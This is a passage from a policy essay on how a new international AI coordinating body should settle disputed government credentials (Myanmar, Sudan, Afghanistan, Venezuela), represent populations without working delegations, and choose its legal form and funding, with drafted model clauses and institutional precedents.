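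| UNCTAD conference, October 2025 | Nobody |

The International Court of Justice let the military's lawyers represent Myanmar because the parties to a case are states, not particular governments. This allowed the Rohingya case to continue, but it also meant that the military was defending Myanmar in The Hague while Kyaw Moe Tun denounced the military in New York.

In June 2021, the International Labour Organization received rival claims to represent Myanmar and accredited neither side while the UN's decision was pending. Because governments nominate the worker and employer delegates to its conference, a dispute over the government can leave unions and businesses without representation too. A body that lets each constituency choose its own representatives would avoid this.

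UNCTAD also tried to follow the Assembly. When two delegations arrived at its conference in October 2025, its committee took no action "pending guidance" from the Assembly's Credentials Committee and so accredited neither, according to UNCTAD's *Report of the Credentials Committee* (2025). Less than two months later, the Assembly's committee deferred its own decision again. A clause that only requires a body to "follow the UN" is therefore ambiguous, because copying the UN's formal decision left the seat empty, while copying its seating arrangements would have admitted Kyaw Moe Tun's side.

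ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, limited the rank of Myanmar's representative instead of choosing which government to recognise. In October 2021 it barred the junta's leader, Min Aung Hlaing, from its summit and invited a "non-political representative". The generals refused to send one for three years, then sent the top civil servant in their foreign ministry to the 2024 summit. This kept a working link open without letting Min Aung Hlaing appear alongside other heads of government. But a civil servant takes orders from the ministry, so "non-political" describes the representative's rank more accurately than their independence. ASEAN also applied the limit unevenly, letting the junta's defence minister keep attending meetings of defence ministers.

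The World Bank has a written policy on governments that take or keep power by means their constitution does not allow. Before making new loans, it considers whether the government:

- controls the country effectively;
- has a reasonable degree of stability and public acceptance;
- accepts the state's past obligations;
- has recognition from other countries, particularly its neighbours.

When deciding whether to deal with a disputed government, the Bank also looks at what other international organisations are doing. Dealing with such a government does not imply approval. The Bank treats payments on existing loans separately from new lending. An AI body could usefully make the same distinction, continuing to exchange accident reports under an old arrangement while refusing to start a new training programme. The Bank paused payments to Myanmar in 2021. It also paused payments to Afghanistan,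 and later sent money there through UN agencies and charities.

The split over Venezuela was even wider. In 2019, dozens of governments recognised the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as interim president. The Organization of American States seated his envoy, while the UN continued to seat President Nicolás Maduro's. The IMF dealt with neither government because its members did not agree on which one to recognise. As a result, Venezuela could not use about $5 billion in reserve assets that the IMF allocated to it in 2021.

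### Disputed governments in WAICO

SESEC lists Myanmar, Sudan and Venezuela as WAICO members but does not identify the authorities that signed for them. The three cases are quite different.

Sudan's case is the clearest. Its ambassador to China, Omer Mohamed Ahmed Siddig, signed on 31 July 2026, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China deals with the army-led government, which also holds Sudan's UN seat, so the same side represents Sudan in both places. But that government can hardly report on AI or robots in areas its enemies control, and it would have an obvious motive to leave its enemies' drones out of the civilian category.

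Venezuela was among the 29 countries that signed in Shanghai, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The UN Credentials Committee had accepted the Maduro government's credentials in 2024. In January 2026, American forces had seized Maduro, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, had become acting president. The authorities in Caracas almost certainly sent the signatory, and Venezuela had no rival delegation at the UN comparable to Myanmar's.

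Different sides probably speak for Myanmar in Shanghai and New York. Neither SESEC nor Reuters names the person who signed for Myanmar, but Naypyidaw is by far the most likely to have sent them. In May 2026, China's ambassador signed a funding agreement with Naypyidaw's deputy foreign minister, according to Eleven Media Group's *Myanmar, China sign agreement fund transfer for 2026 Mekong-Lancang Cooperation Special Fund* (2026).

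That does not make the signature invalid. Under the general law of treaties, a signature without proper authority has no effect unless the state later confirms it, but this doesn't settle who can confirm it. In practice, the office that receives the ratification documents decides whose it will accept. Resolution 396 (V) is addressed to UN bodies and agencies, and WAICO is neither, so it can ignore the Assembly's seating decisions without breaking any rule. The NUG could announce that it rejects the agreement, and the Council could carry on as before.

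A later change of government would be harder to handle. If the authorities in Naypyidaw have only signed the agreement by then, the new government can decline to ratify it. If they have ratified it, Myanmar is a member and the new government must either honour the agreement or withdraw from it.

The two delegations could also take opposite positions on the same subject. When governments negotiate "common understandings" for the UN Dialogue in May 2027, Myanmar's invitation would presumably go to Kyaw Moe Tun's mission, while Naypyidaw's officials might be aligning national AI rules in Shanghai. Anyone comparing national programmes would then find two positions for Myanmar, so a public register should show which authority supplied each entry.

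The strongest objection to seating the government in Naypyidaw is that WAICO's training and introductions to suppliers could help it build surveillance systems. Both cover only civilian AI, but a facial-recognition camera network counts as civilian when the police run it, so that limit would protect very few people in a country at civil war. The argument for seating it is that it also controls the hospitals, ports and weather services in the cities, and the NUG's envoy in New York cannot install anything in them.

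SESEC's summary of the agreement does not mention a credentials procedure. The Council may have to write one into its own rules, possibly while it has only a few members. China has close relations with the authorities in Naypyidaw, so the Council is unlikely to seat Myanmar's National Unity Government under the first version of those rules.

### Which test should a new body adopt?

The table applies three tests to four of these disputes, using Britain's 1950 wording for control.

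| Test | Somalia, 1993 | Sudan, 2025 | Afghanistan, 2026 | Myanmar, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits at the UN? | Nobody | The army-led government | The fallen republic's envoy | The ousted elected government's envoy |
| Who controls nearly all the territory? | Nobody | Nobody | The Taliban | Nobody |
| Who has a claim from a free election? | Nobody | Nobody | The fallen republic, weakly | The NUG, from the 2020 election |

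If the body follows the UN General Assembly's decision on who represents a state, its small secretariat avoids a dispute it cannot win. The Assembly includes nearly every state and has a committee to examine credentials. A shared answer also stops a claimant from collecting seats in minor organisations as evidence of recognition, so claimants have reason to concentrate on the UN. However, whoever holds the UN seat benefits from delay, which can last a very long time. The Nationalists in Taiwan kept China's seat until 1971, 22 years after they had lost the mainland.

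Effective control is the strongest test on practical grounds. A body that needs accident reports or wants countries to act on its warnings has to deal with whoever runs the ministries. But this rewards seizing them. It also encourages a group that is losing a war to hold the capital regardless of the losses, since few foreign diplomats will measure control village by village. Under the strict British wording, the test does not settle who speaks for Sudan or Myanmar.

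The argument for seating only governments with a democratic origin is that it gives plotters one more reason not to attempt a coup. Haiti suggests that organisations can keep to such a rule for years, although it took the threat of an American-led invasion to restore the president. The rule also gives generals a reason to stage elections. Burma Campaign UK's allies called Myanmar's most recent election a sham, and a credentials committee would have to judge whether they were right. An exiled government's mandate also expires. The Afghan republic's last presidential term would have ended in 2025, and the parliament that Myanmar elected in 2020 had a five-year term. Many WAICO members would fail this test themselves, so they could not accept it.

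A case-by-case vote openly treats seating a government as a political choice, and it is reasonable for the members who will have to work with the delegation to make that choice. They can also weigh facts that the drafters of a rule did not foresee, as the UN General Assembly did for Libya in 2011. But claimants will offer members contracts, military bases or votes in other bodies in return for support, and in a body with a dominant member, that member's allies will usually win.

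Leaving the seat empty avoids rewarding either side. The Credentials Committee chose this option for Cambodia in 1997, partly because governments did not want to disturb efforts at national reconciliation. But it also lets a rival that could never win the seat deprive the other side of it by making a claim that looks serious. The population also has no official voice while the seat is empty, unless the body finds another way to hear from it.

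For a coordinating body that shares information and convenes others, the best default is to follow the UN's decisions on who represents each state. This settles most cases at once and takes no extra work. Its main weakness is that the recognized government may have no control at home. Founders can reduce that problem by letting technical staff talk to whoever does.

The Doha Process, a UN-led series of meetings on Afghanistan, is a precedent. The Taliban do not hold Afghanistan's UN seat, but they take part in the process's working groups on drugs and the private sector, according to Khaama Press' *UN to Hold Afghanistan Envoys Meeting in Doha on December 6–7* (2026). Their attendance at the June 2024 meeting led to arguments about the role of Afghan women and civil society in the talks. An AI body should expect the same arguments and publish whom it meets and what they discuss.

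### A model credentials clause

A member state keeps its membership and duties when its government changes, divides or collapses. Its head of state, head of government or foreign minister shall name its delegates in writing. The seat is disputed only if at least five members object to a delegation or support a rival one, and a credentials committee shall then report within 60 days. While the seat is disputed, the delegation that sits for the state in the UN General Assembly shall fill it, even if the UN has only deferred its decision. That delegation may speak and vote, but it may not accept new obligations, money or equipment for the state. If nobody sits for the state at the UN, the seat stays empty and does not count towards a quorum or a majority. The secretariat may exchange safety and technical information with any authority that runs the relevant services in a territory, and shall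 publish a record of each contact. Such contact does not imply recognition or give the authority a seat, vote, money or equipment. The committee shall review each disputed seat and each such contact every year. After three years, and every two years from then on, members shall vote on whether to seat another delegation or leave the seat empty. Either change needs two-thirds of the votes for and against, and does not affect earlier decisions. If a state with a disputed government is not yet a member, neither side may join on its behalf, but the delegation that sits for it at the UN may attend as an observer.

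The threshold of five members prevents one hostile neighbour, or one armed group claiming to be the government, from putting a government's seat in doubt. A very small body would need a lower number. Leaving an empty seat out of the count prevents a state's absence from making decisions harder to pass. In a body of 38 where decisions need the votes of more than half of all members, excluding one empty seat lowers the minimum from 20 votes to 19.

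The compulsory vote after three years is the main departure from UN practice. It might produce a bad decision or a lobbying campaign that deferral would have avoided. But members could otherwise defer the question indefinitely, and they should have to say openly from time to time that they still prefer the existing arrangement. If no proposal gets a two-thirds majority, that arrangement continues.

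Under this clause, Kyaw Moe Tun's side could observe a new body but could not join it on Myanmar's behalf. The government in Naypyidaw would probably resent even that and might refuse all contact. If it did not refuse, the secretariat could still ask the ministry that licenses factories there about an accident with a robot arm, and pass on another country's warning about the same model. Afghanistan would be in a similar position. Sudan's army-led government could join in the ordinary way unless five members objected, in which case it would have to wait as an observer.

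## Representing people whose state cannot send a working delegation

If a new AI body followed the UN on credentials, Afghanistan's envoy in New York would have a seat in it. He would still have no ministry to brief him and no way to carry out the body's recommendations. An undisputed government can be in much the same position if war or poverty has left its ministries without staff. A seat does not provide the expertise, travel money or contact with the people affected that a working delegation needs.

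### What people in these places have at stake

Aid agencies often use biometric software, which matches a fingerprint, face or iris to a record, to decide who gets food. In June 2019 the World Food Programme partly suspended aid in Sanaa, Yemen's capital, after a dispute with the Houthi authorities that was partly about biometric registration. The agency wanted registration to stop people from diverting food, and the Houthis objected to the agency controlling the data. About 850,000 people went without that aid for roughly two months. Yemen's recognised government, which did not run Sanaa, held the country's UN seat throughout.

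People may also have fled the government that holds their country's seat. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that Bangladesh had given Myanmar personal data, including biometrics, that the UN refugee agency had collected from Rohingya refugees. The agency said it had asked for their consent, but many refugees told Human Rights Watch they thought they were only registering for aid. Neither government was likely to complain on their behalf, since Bangladesh had shared the data and Myanmar's military had driven them out. Myanmar also denies most of them citizenship.

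Armed drones raise the same problem. UN investigators reported in 2021 that forces allied with Libya's government in Tripoli had used drones against retreating fighters the year before. One model, the Kargu-2, could attack without a link to an operator, though the investigators did not establish that it had picked a human target by itself. In Sudan both the army and its enemies use drones, but the army's side holds the UN seat and has much more reason to report strikes on its power stations than strikes it carries out. A civilian coordinating body could handle the fingerprints but would have to leave the drones to the weapons talks in Geneva, where weak states face the same obstacles.

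A government that lacks only staff or money needs help getting them. If a government does not reach the people concerned, or is harming them, someone else has to bring the evidence.

### Trustees from outside

The most ambitious substitute so far was the UN Council for Namibia. South Africa had ruled Namibia since the First World War. In 1966 the General Assembly ended South Africa's mandate, and the next year it created the council to administer Namibia until independence. South Africa stayed and kept the council out, so the council had to work from abroad.

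The Assembly appointed states to the council and at first gave Namibians no formal place on it. The council grew from 11 members in 1967 to 31 by the end of 1978. By then, according to the United Nations' *Article 81*, it held full membership for Namibia in the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the ILO, and associate membership in three other agencies. In 1982 it also joined the committee that oversees the UN refugee agency (UNHCR, *Membership of Namibia, represented by the United Nations Council for Namibia*, 1982). The council issued 789 travel documents to Namibians who could not get them from South Africa, and more than 90 countries agreed to accept them.

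The UN's legal counsel advised that the council could sign treaties for Namibia, but that an independent government would be free to drop them. This is a sensible rule for any body that represents people in place of their government, though it gives the other parties less reason to rely on that body's signature.

In 1997, when Somalia had no government, an American company called World Class Domains became the trustee of the country's internet domain, .so, and nobody supervised it. IANA, the ICANN department that keeps the register of domains, reports in *Redelegation of the .SO Top-Level Domain* that the company "parked" the domain until Somalia had an official government, so nobody could register a name. It also reports that for long periods none of the company's servers worked, and that letters to its listed address did not arrive.

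Over the years, several people claiming to represent Somali ministries had approached ICANN. In 2008 the transitional government's telecommunications ministry applied to run Somalia's internet domain, and the ITU's backing helped ICANN decide whom to believe. The domain's technical contact objected that he was holding it "in trust for the people of Somalia", with the agreement of one contact of Somali origin. He then stopped answering IANA's questions.

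ICANN's board gave the .so domain to the ministry in February 2009 and waived the requirement to run it from inside the country. An outside firm, GMO, signed a contract in June 2010, trained Somali technicians and handed over the technical work, according to Ibrahim in *Brief(er) history of .so ccTLD*. A new Somali regulator took full control in March 2018, Xinhua (2018) reported. This arrangement worked much better than the earlier one, in which World Class Domains kept .so for nearly 12 years with no duty to do anything and no date for giving it up. GMO probably did better because it had a specific job and people to hand it over to.

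### Committees inside the country

The Global Fund normally takes applications from a national committee on which government, civil society, business and aid agencies have an equal voice. The committee prepares the application, nominates the organisation that will receive the money and oversees how it performs. The Global Fund's *Country Coordinating Mechanism Policy* (2018) requires each non-government group to choose its own representatives through a documented process. The committee must include people living with HIV and people from groups at particular risk, but the secretariat can waive the requirement for at-risk groups where membership would put someone in danger.

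The policy also lets other organisations apply in three exceptional situations. The first covers "countries without a legitimate government", a phrase the policy does not define. The second covers wars, disasters and complex emergencies, for which the Fund refers to declarations by bodies such as the UN's humanitarian office. The third covers countries that suppress civil society or refuse to work with it. These applicants don't have to meet the committee rules, but under later Global Fund guidance they are still expected to show that they included a range of groups.

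In practice the exception can be narrow. Aidspan's *Global Fund Report Reveals Lenient Interpretation by Secretariat of CCM Requirements* describes an earlier round in which all 88 applications from country committees were eligible and none of the 20 from other national organisations were. Some of those 20 may have come from countries with a working committee, so the figures do not prove that the Fund turned away people with no other way to apply.

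The Fund can also get help to people without settling who governs them. From 2015 to 2017 UNICEF, the UN children's agency, held a malaria grant for Somalia. Global Fund records show that the grant's goals covered Somaliland, which claims independence, as well as Puntland and areas further south. But whoever controls a territory can still block the work. *Global AIDS fund quits Myanmar, cites restrictions* (Schuettler, 2005) reported that the Fund left Myanmar in 2005 because the junta restricted travel. That ended a plan to spend nearly $100 million over five years in a country with up to 610,000 people living with HIV. Other donors had to set up a replacement fund.

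A coordinating body could use similar committees to collect evidence. One in Yemen might include hospital staff, telecoms engineers and displaced people who depend on fingerprint checks for food. It would cost far less than a malaria programme, but its members could face arrest for describing how the authorities use surveillance. The body would need to let some members serve confidentially, so outsiders could not check whom those members represented.

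### Governments that pool their delegations

The g7+, founded in 2010, is a group of twenty countries affected by conflict, including Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen. Their ministers choose the chair, and a small secretariat works from Timor-Leste. In 2011 the group persuaded donors to endorse a "New Deal" that promised fragile states more say over aid, and it later pushed for a goal on peace and institutions in the UN's development agenda. Reviews found that donors changed their practices much less than they had promised, but a minister from one of these countries, acting alone, could hardly have won even the promise. The g7+ could also negotiate jointly on AI, provided nobody treats it as representing people whom its member governments ignore.

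Small island states have shared costs through joint offices and committees. Several Eastern Caribbean countries have a joint delegation in Geneva that follows the WTO for all of them. Their regional organisation runs it, and each country keeps its own membership and vote. Pacific island countries share a committee for Global Fund grants, according to MSH's *Global Fund Country and Regional Coordinating Mechanisms*. Adding a joint AI attaché to an office like the one in Geneva would be cheap. The arrangement suits countries that want similar things, but the attaché needs a rule for when they disagree, such as speaking only on points that all of them have approved.

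A regional organisation can also hold a seat. The African Union became a full member of the G20 in 2023, and the head of state who chairs the Union that year represents it. With 55 members, the Union has difficulty agreeing quickly on detailed positions, though it adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024. People in a country that the Union has suspended after a coup may also have no part in forming its position. A regional seat is a useful addition for countries that can take part in the region's decisions, but it would have added little for Sudan after the Union suspended it in 2021.

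### Experts who take no instructions

Because the UN Panel's experts serve in a personal capacity, one who comes from a fragile state cannot claim to speak for it.

The UN's special rapporteurs are a better precedent. The Human Rights Council appoints these unpaid experts to report on a country or a subject. In 2023 Tom Andrews, the rapporteur on Myanmar, identified companies in Singapore that had supplied the country's military. Singapore investigated, and a year later he found that the trade had fallen by nearly 90%. He had no vote and did not represent Myanmar in any body. His evidence worked because Singapore's government could act on it and cared about its reputation. A rapporteur on AI could similarly trace who supplies a face-recognition system to a militia. But one outsider decides which harms to investigate, and people in the country cannot replace that person.

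### Arrears

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a country that owes two years' dues can lose its vote, sometimes over small sums. In January 2021, Niger needed to pay only $6,733 to restore its vote, and the Central African Republic $29,395 (Africanews, 2021). *Letter dated 3 September 2025 from the Secretary-General* (Guterres, 2025) listed four states over the limit. Venezuela had to pay $115.6 million to get back under it, while Afghanistan, Bolivia and São Tomé and Príncipe needed to pay just under $2 million combined.

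A state loses its UN vote when its arrears reach a limit based on the size of its own dues, so a large contributor can owe billions and still vote. The United States owed the UN more than $4 billion in February 2026 and had just paid about $160 million, according to Reuters (2026). It was still able to vote against the UN Panel's appointment that month. Afghanistan's dues are about $200,000 a year, and its arrears kept it from voting on a resolution about Palestine in May 2024, as Afghanistan International's *Afghanistan Temporarily Loses UN Voting Rights Due To Unpaid Dues* reported.

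In October 2025 the Assembly accepted that Bolivia and São Tomé and Príncipe could not pay, and let them vote until the session ended the following September. Afghanistan did not get the same treatment, and its envoy argued that the Taliban's failures were beyond his country's control, the United Nations reported. An applicant has to write at least two weeks before the contributions committee meets and is supposed to give the fullest possible supporting information, according to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions*. That is hard for a mission whose opponents control the finance ministry. Ghana, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines and Togo used the simpler remedy of paying enough to bring their arrears below the limit, which they had done by February 2026, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

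A new body can avoid most of this by charging the poorest members a token fee and taking away a vote only when a state owes both two years' dues and more than a fixed sum, say $50,000. If 20 countries each paid $5,000 a year, forgiving all of them would cost $100,000. A state should get the exemption automatically if its government is in dispute or the UN lists it as in a major emergency. The UN asked its agencies to waive Namibia's fees while the council represented it. ICANN's group for national domains charged nothing when the Somali ministry applied in 2010, according to the ministry's application to ICANN.

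### Travel, visas, languages and too many meetings

Suppose a trip to Geneva costs $4,000, including flights, a visa and five nights in a hotel. Sending one delegate from each of 40 countries to two meetings a year would then cost $320,000. Three full-time advisers shared by those delegations might cost another $450,000. These rough figures suggest that the total would be modest for an organisation with a few dozen members. If the budget covered only half of it, the advisers would probably be the better choice. From 2003 to 2015, a fund for the Codex food-standards commission helped more than 2,000 people from developing countries attend its meetings. Its successor concentrates on building expertise at home, because a delegate without supporting staff there has little to contribute.

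Paying for travel does not help people who cannot get a visa. In June 2025 the United States barred most visitors from 12 countries, including Afghanistan, Haiti, Libya, Myanmar, Somalia, Sudan and Yemen. Diplomats on UN business are exempt, but a campaigner from Mogadishu would normally need an ordinary visitor's visa. If the ban still applies in May 2027, many of the people with first-hand knowledge of the problems in this section will be unable to attend the UN Dialogue in New York. Wallach and Marchant wanted the founding congress of their committee to meet in a "relatively neutral" country, and visa rules should count when judging neutrality. Letting people take part by video also helps. When the United States refused visas to Palestinian officials in September 2025, the General Assembly voted by 145 to five to let their president speak by video.

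The UN's six official languages do not include Dari, Somali, Burmese or Haitian Creole. AI can now translate a draft into any of them for almost nothing, though a person should check any text that members will vote on. Interpretation at meetings costs more, but an adviser who speaks French or Arabic can cover much of the need.

A small mission also can't attend two meetings at once, which is how Afghanistan missed its speaking slot in September. A coordinating body should make all its decisions in one week of the year, send out papers a month ahead and let absent members comment in writing. Aneja and Gupta want the UN Dialogue to hold recurring regional meetings with their own funding and a real say in its priorities. These would shorten journeys but add to the number of meetings unless they replaced some of the central ones.

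### When a substitute displaces people's own choice

An unelected substitute can become the official representative of people who never chose it. In 1976 the General Assembly called SWAPO, the main Namibian liberation movement, the "sole and authentic" representative of the Namibian people. The Organization of African Unity had backed SWAPO partly because it was fighting South Africa, and SWAPO refused to work with rivals that were not fighting. One of them, SWANU, asked for the same status but remained a petitioner. The same year, an Assembly committee refused to hear a member of another group because the UN council considered that group a willing participant in a South African-sponsored constitutional conference. Several governments objected that the committee should have listened and judged for itself.

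Namibians first voted in a free national election in 1989, and SWAPO won 57% of the vote. The Assembly had therefore picked the movement that most voters preferred, but 43% voted for other parties, and 13 years of UN money and recognition may have helped SWAPO win. Substitutes can also become reluctant to give up their role. The technical contact for .so opposed the domain's transfer, even though Somalis had got almost no use out of it for more than a decade.

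Leaving a seat empty also has consequences, because the other members keep making decisions and someone less suitable may take the seat. Before the council joined the FAO, South Africa had extended its own fishing waters to include Namibia's coast. The council concluded that South Africa had in effect come to represent Namibia under an FAO fishing agreement, and probably under many other treaties. Elsewhere, Somalis waited years for a working internet domain, and patients in Myanmar lost a programme.

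I find neither side of this argument decisive for every kind of task.

 

The reply is convincing for evidence and services. If someone reports that a scanner rejects farm workers with worn fingertips, a later Somali or Afghan government loses no freedom. Consent is different because a substitute that agrees to share a population's fingerprints with a foreign agency makes a choice that no later government can fully reverse, since nobody can take the data back. The objection is therefore a good reason to limit what a substitute may agree to, while the harm of leaving a seat empty is a good reason to let a substitute speak.

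### Conditions for a substitute

The clause below creates an "advocate" who speaks for a population without occupying the state's seat.

> If a member state cannot send a working delegation, or its delegation cannot or will not speak for part of the population, members may appoint an advocate for the people concerned by a two-thirds majority, not counting abstentions. Those people's organisations, including organisations of people displaced abroad, must nominate the candidates, and members must publish the reasons for their choice. The advocate may present evidence, comment on drafts and require a written reply, but only on safety, personal data and access to services. The advocate has no vote and may not accept obligations, money or equipment for the state. At least twice a year, the advocate must consult the people concerned in their own languages and publish their views, including disagreements,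 without naming anyone this could endanger. The appointment lasts two years, and members may renew it once or end it early if a working delegation arrives. Nobody may serve for more than four years.

The time limit applies to each advocate and not to the role, because people may need representation for longer than one advocate's term. Under this clause, Somalis would have had at least two advocates during their country's long absence from the General Assembly in the 1990s, each chosen through a new round of nominations. Without money for consultations, the advocate will mostly hear from exiles with reliable internet access, so the budget should cover them.

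Recognised governments will dislike the words "cannot or will not", since other members could use them to appoint a critic as an advocate, and some governments may refuse to join as a result. Founders could limit advocates to states whose seat is empty or in dispute, which would cover Afghanistan and Myanmar. People in Houthi-held Sanaa would then have no advocate, because nobody at the UN disputes who holds Yemen's seat.

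## Founding, funding and ending the body

Employing advocates and shared advisers and paying travel grants requires an organisation that can sign contracts and hold a bank account. Founders can create one by treaty or UN General Assembly resolution, as a programme inside an existing organisation, or as a private association that may later become intergovernmental.

### Four legal routes

| Route | Speed | Independence | Durability |
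|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Usually years, though WAICO went from proposal to signing in about one | High on paper, with its own staff, budget and legal status | High, because members have to leave one by one |
| General Assembly resolution | Months | Low, because the Assembly sets the terms and UN staff run the office | Lasts as long as the Assembly renews it |
| Programme inside an existing organisation | Weeks or months | Low, because the host controls staff and money | Depends on the host's budget and leaders |
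| Private association | Weeks | High towards governments, lower towards whoever pays | Depends on fees and on one country's law |

A treaty gives a body its own legal status, and the host country usually agrees to exempt it from taxes and most lawsuits. But ratification can be slow even when few ratifications are required. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five, and it had none nearly two years after it opened for signature, according to Magliveras.

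A General Assembly resolution needs no ratification. The UN Dialogue met less than 11 months after resolution 79/325 created it, and every member state could take part from the first day. But the Assembly can also rewrite or drop the Dialogue's mandate, and the UN's troubles affect the Dialogue. At the July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised, some participants thought the way forward was unclear partly because the UN's leadership was changing.

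A programme inside an existing organisation can start even sooner. The AI for Good Global Commission first met six days after its launch, at a summit the ITU was already running. A host can withdraw staff it has lent, but founders can buy services from a host without letting it make their decisions. The Global Fund began in 2002 as a Swiss foundation with its own board, while its staff worked on WHO contracts until the end of 2008.

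An association is the easiest kind of body to found, since a few organisations can register one under national law. It can give companies and NGOs votes from the start, although governments may then be slower to take it seriously.

### How the lighthouse association became intergovernmental

Lighthouse authorities founded the association IALA in 1957, with its seat in France. Makers of lights and buoys could join as industrial members. Its best-known achievement was getting countries to agree, by 1980 and without a treaty, on a single buoy system with two regional versions. In the 1970s the world had more than 30 systems, so a marker that meant "pass on the left" in one port could mean something else in the next.

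In 2014 its members decided to seek intergovernmental status, partly to gain more standing with governments. A diplomatic conference in Kuala Lumpur adopted a convention in February 2020. The convention opened for signature in January 2021 and took effect in August 2024, after 30 states had ratified it. The conversion took ten years, but the association kept working throughout, so the delay did little harm to shipping.

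Companies kept a place in the new organisation without getting a vote. IALA's *General Regulations, Including Financial Regulations* (2025) class manufacturers, distributors and paid technical advisers as "Affiliate Industrial Members". These members have their own assembly, which approves the terms of reference of a group that represents them. They can also attend IALA's General Assembly, receive its proposals about four months ahead and comment in writing. Only member states vote, including on standards. Only member states receive the Council's papers, so companies may learn late about matters that never reach the General Assembly, which normally meets every three years.

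The industrial members probably lost little, because national authorities already held the votes in the old association. Conversion would be much harder for an AI association that had given companies votes, since those companies would have to agree to lose them. Founders who expect to convert should either reserve votes for public bodies or write down at the start that company votes end when the treaty takes effect.

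An existing body can also become a treaty organisation quickly. The Global Green Growth Institute (GGGI) in Seoul began as a South Korean foundation in 2010 and became a treaty organisation in October 2012. Its agreement needed only three ratifications to take effect.

A hosted programme or an association is enough for a body that compares programmes and convenes other organisations. A treaty takes longer, but is worth the wait if members want to add inspection or binding rules, or if the body needs protection from the host country's courts.

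### What happened to Wallach and Marchant's plan

Wallach and Marchant's proposed coordinating committee never chose a permanent legal form. The Building Global Infrastructure for the Agile Governance of AI project brought experts together to develop the idea. Its organisers planned an International Congress for the Governance of AI in Prague in April 2020. They postponed it because of the pandemic and held sessions online in 2021, but no permanent committee followed.

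Wallach had meanwhile helped to propose housing the committee in the G20 instead. *Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach, 2020), written for the G20's network of research institutes, called for a permanent committee of heads of government and representatives of other groups, with co-chairs who would change every year. A separate secretariat would bring in civil society and countries outside the G20.

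The G20 has no permanent staff, so this plan needed new money as well as every member's agreement. Jelinek and colleagues recognised that these requirements might prevent the committee from starting. They suggested starting with a voluntary forum, which would need no reform of the G20 and could test the rules for a later committee. The G20 set up neither the forum nor the committee.

The pandemic probably explains the lost momentum better than it explains the outcome. People can exchange ideas online, but a permanent committee also needed staff and money, and the 2018 proposal had left open who would provide them. By 2021, governments interested in AI could already work through GPAI and UNESCO. Jelinek and colleagues also expected large powers to resist a committee that might reduce their influence. This explanation is an inference from the plan's timing and design, and the organisers may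 have had other reasons. It still suggests that founders should find a funder and an office before inviting people to a congress.

### WAICO's start-up terms

China gave WAICO a host city and a government sponsor from the start, and collecting signatures was then fairly easy. Eight countries signed on 30 and 31 July 2026, five of them through their ambassadors in Beijing, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Vietnam sent its chargé d'affaires.

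Ratification has been slower, and three countries must complete it before the agreement takes effect. China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November, but three days later a foreign ministry spokesman still spoke of preparing the organisation, according to Yicai. Russia's decree accepting the agreement required its foreign ministry to notify China, Вести.ru reported.

That notice matters because China is the depositary, the government that receives the ratification documents. A country normally counts towards the required three only once China has received its document. No third country appears to have ratified by early December. If none had, the WAICO agreement cannot have taken effect on 26 November, the date Клерк.ру gave.

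A Council of only three members could write the rules for all later members. Applications to join would also need its approval, as Magliveras notes. IALA's threshold of 30 prevented this problem but took more than three years to reach. Founders could keep a low threshold and make early decisions lapse after two years unless a larger membership confirms them.

A member can leave WAICO by giving at least a year's written notice, but must still pay the dues it owes. The notice period is easier to enforce than the debt. The United States gave the WHO a year's notice, but still owed about $260 million when it left in January 2026.

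The Council will set yearly dues according to each country's class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. Magliveras describes ten classes, with an extra one for the least developed countries, and finds the choice of model hard to explain. The model may appeal because it narrows the gap between members' dues. The largest payers in the postal union have traditionally contributed 100 times as much as the poorest countries (50 units against half a unit), while the highest rate in the UN's regular budget is 22,000 times the lowest (22% against 0.001%).

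Even on the narrower scale, one country can provide a large share of the funding. If all 38 founding states joined, and China paid 50 units, seven countries ten each, ten countries three each and the other 20 half a unit each, China would pay 31% of the 160-unit total. The real shares may differ because the Council can also consider each member's level of development and ability to pay.

WAICO may also earn money from joint projects and accept gifts from governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. The Council must approve each gift, and no gift may restrict or distort the organisation's purposes. A robot maker cannot observe the Council's meetings, but it could pay for a training programme that uses its robots. The Council might struggle to call such a gift a distortion, since one of WAICO's functions is to match suppliers with customers.

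### How money shifts control

Members owe assessed dues under an agreed scale and decide together how to spend them, while donors who earmark gifts decide what those gifts are for. By 2022 assessed dues made up less than a fifth of the WHO's budget, and donors had earmarked most of the rest. Governments still voted on the WHO's priorities but could not move earmarked money to them. That year they agreed to raise dues in steps to cover half of the core budget by about 2030.

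An earmarked gift can also use up money that members control. Suppose a body collects $2 million in dues and accepts $3 million for a training programme. Running the programme adds $450,000 in accounting, hiring and office costs, but the donor pays only $210,000 of that. The other $240,000 comes out of the dues, so 12% of the members' money goes to a project that somebody else chose.

Dues can give a large payer power too. When UNESCO admitted Palestine in 2011, American law required the United States to stop paying, and the agency lost 22% of its budget. Limiting each member's share would make such a loss easier to survive, but the other members would have to pay more or accept a smaller organisation.

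The host country has influence even when it pays no more than anyone else. It issues the visas, may own the building and often supplies many junior staff. When IALA holds its General Assembly away from its seat, the country offering to host should promise not to keep out any member's representative, including those of companies. But the promise is "subject to its laws and regulations", which could excuse a refusal. A right to move the meeting is stronger protection. After the United States refused Yasser Arafat a visa in 1988, the UN General Assembly held its debate on Palestine in Geneva.

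Seconded staff work for the body while a government or company pays their salaries. They can bring skills that a small secretariat could not afford, particularly in AI, but they may expect to return to the employer who sent them. In the 1990s, rich countries lent the UN's peacekeeping department many of its military officers for free. Poorer countries could not afford to do the same and objected that they were losing posts and influence. In 1997 the General Assembly restricted the practice to exceptional cases.

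A finance clause for a coordinating body could limit these kinds of influence:

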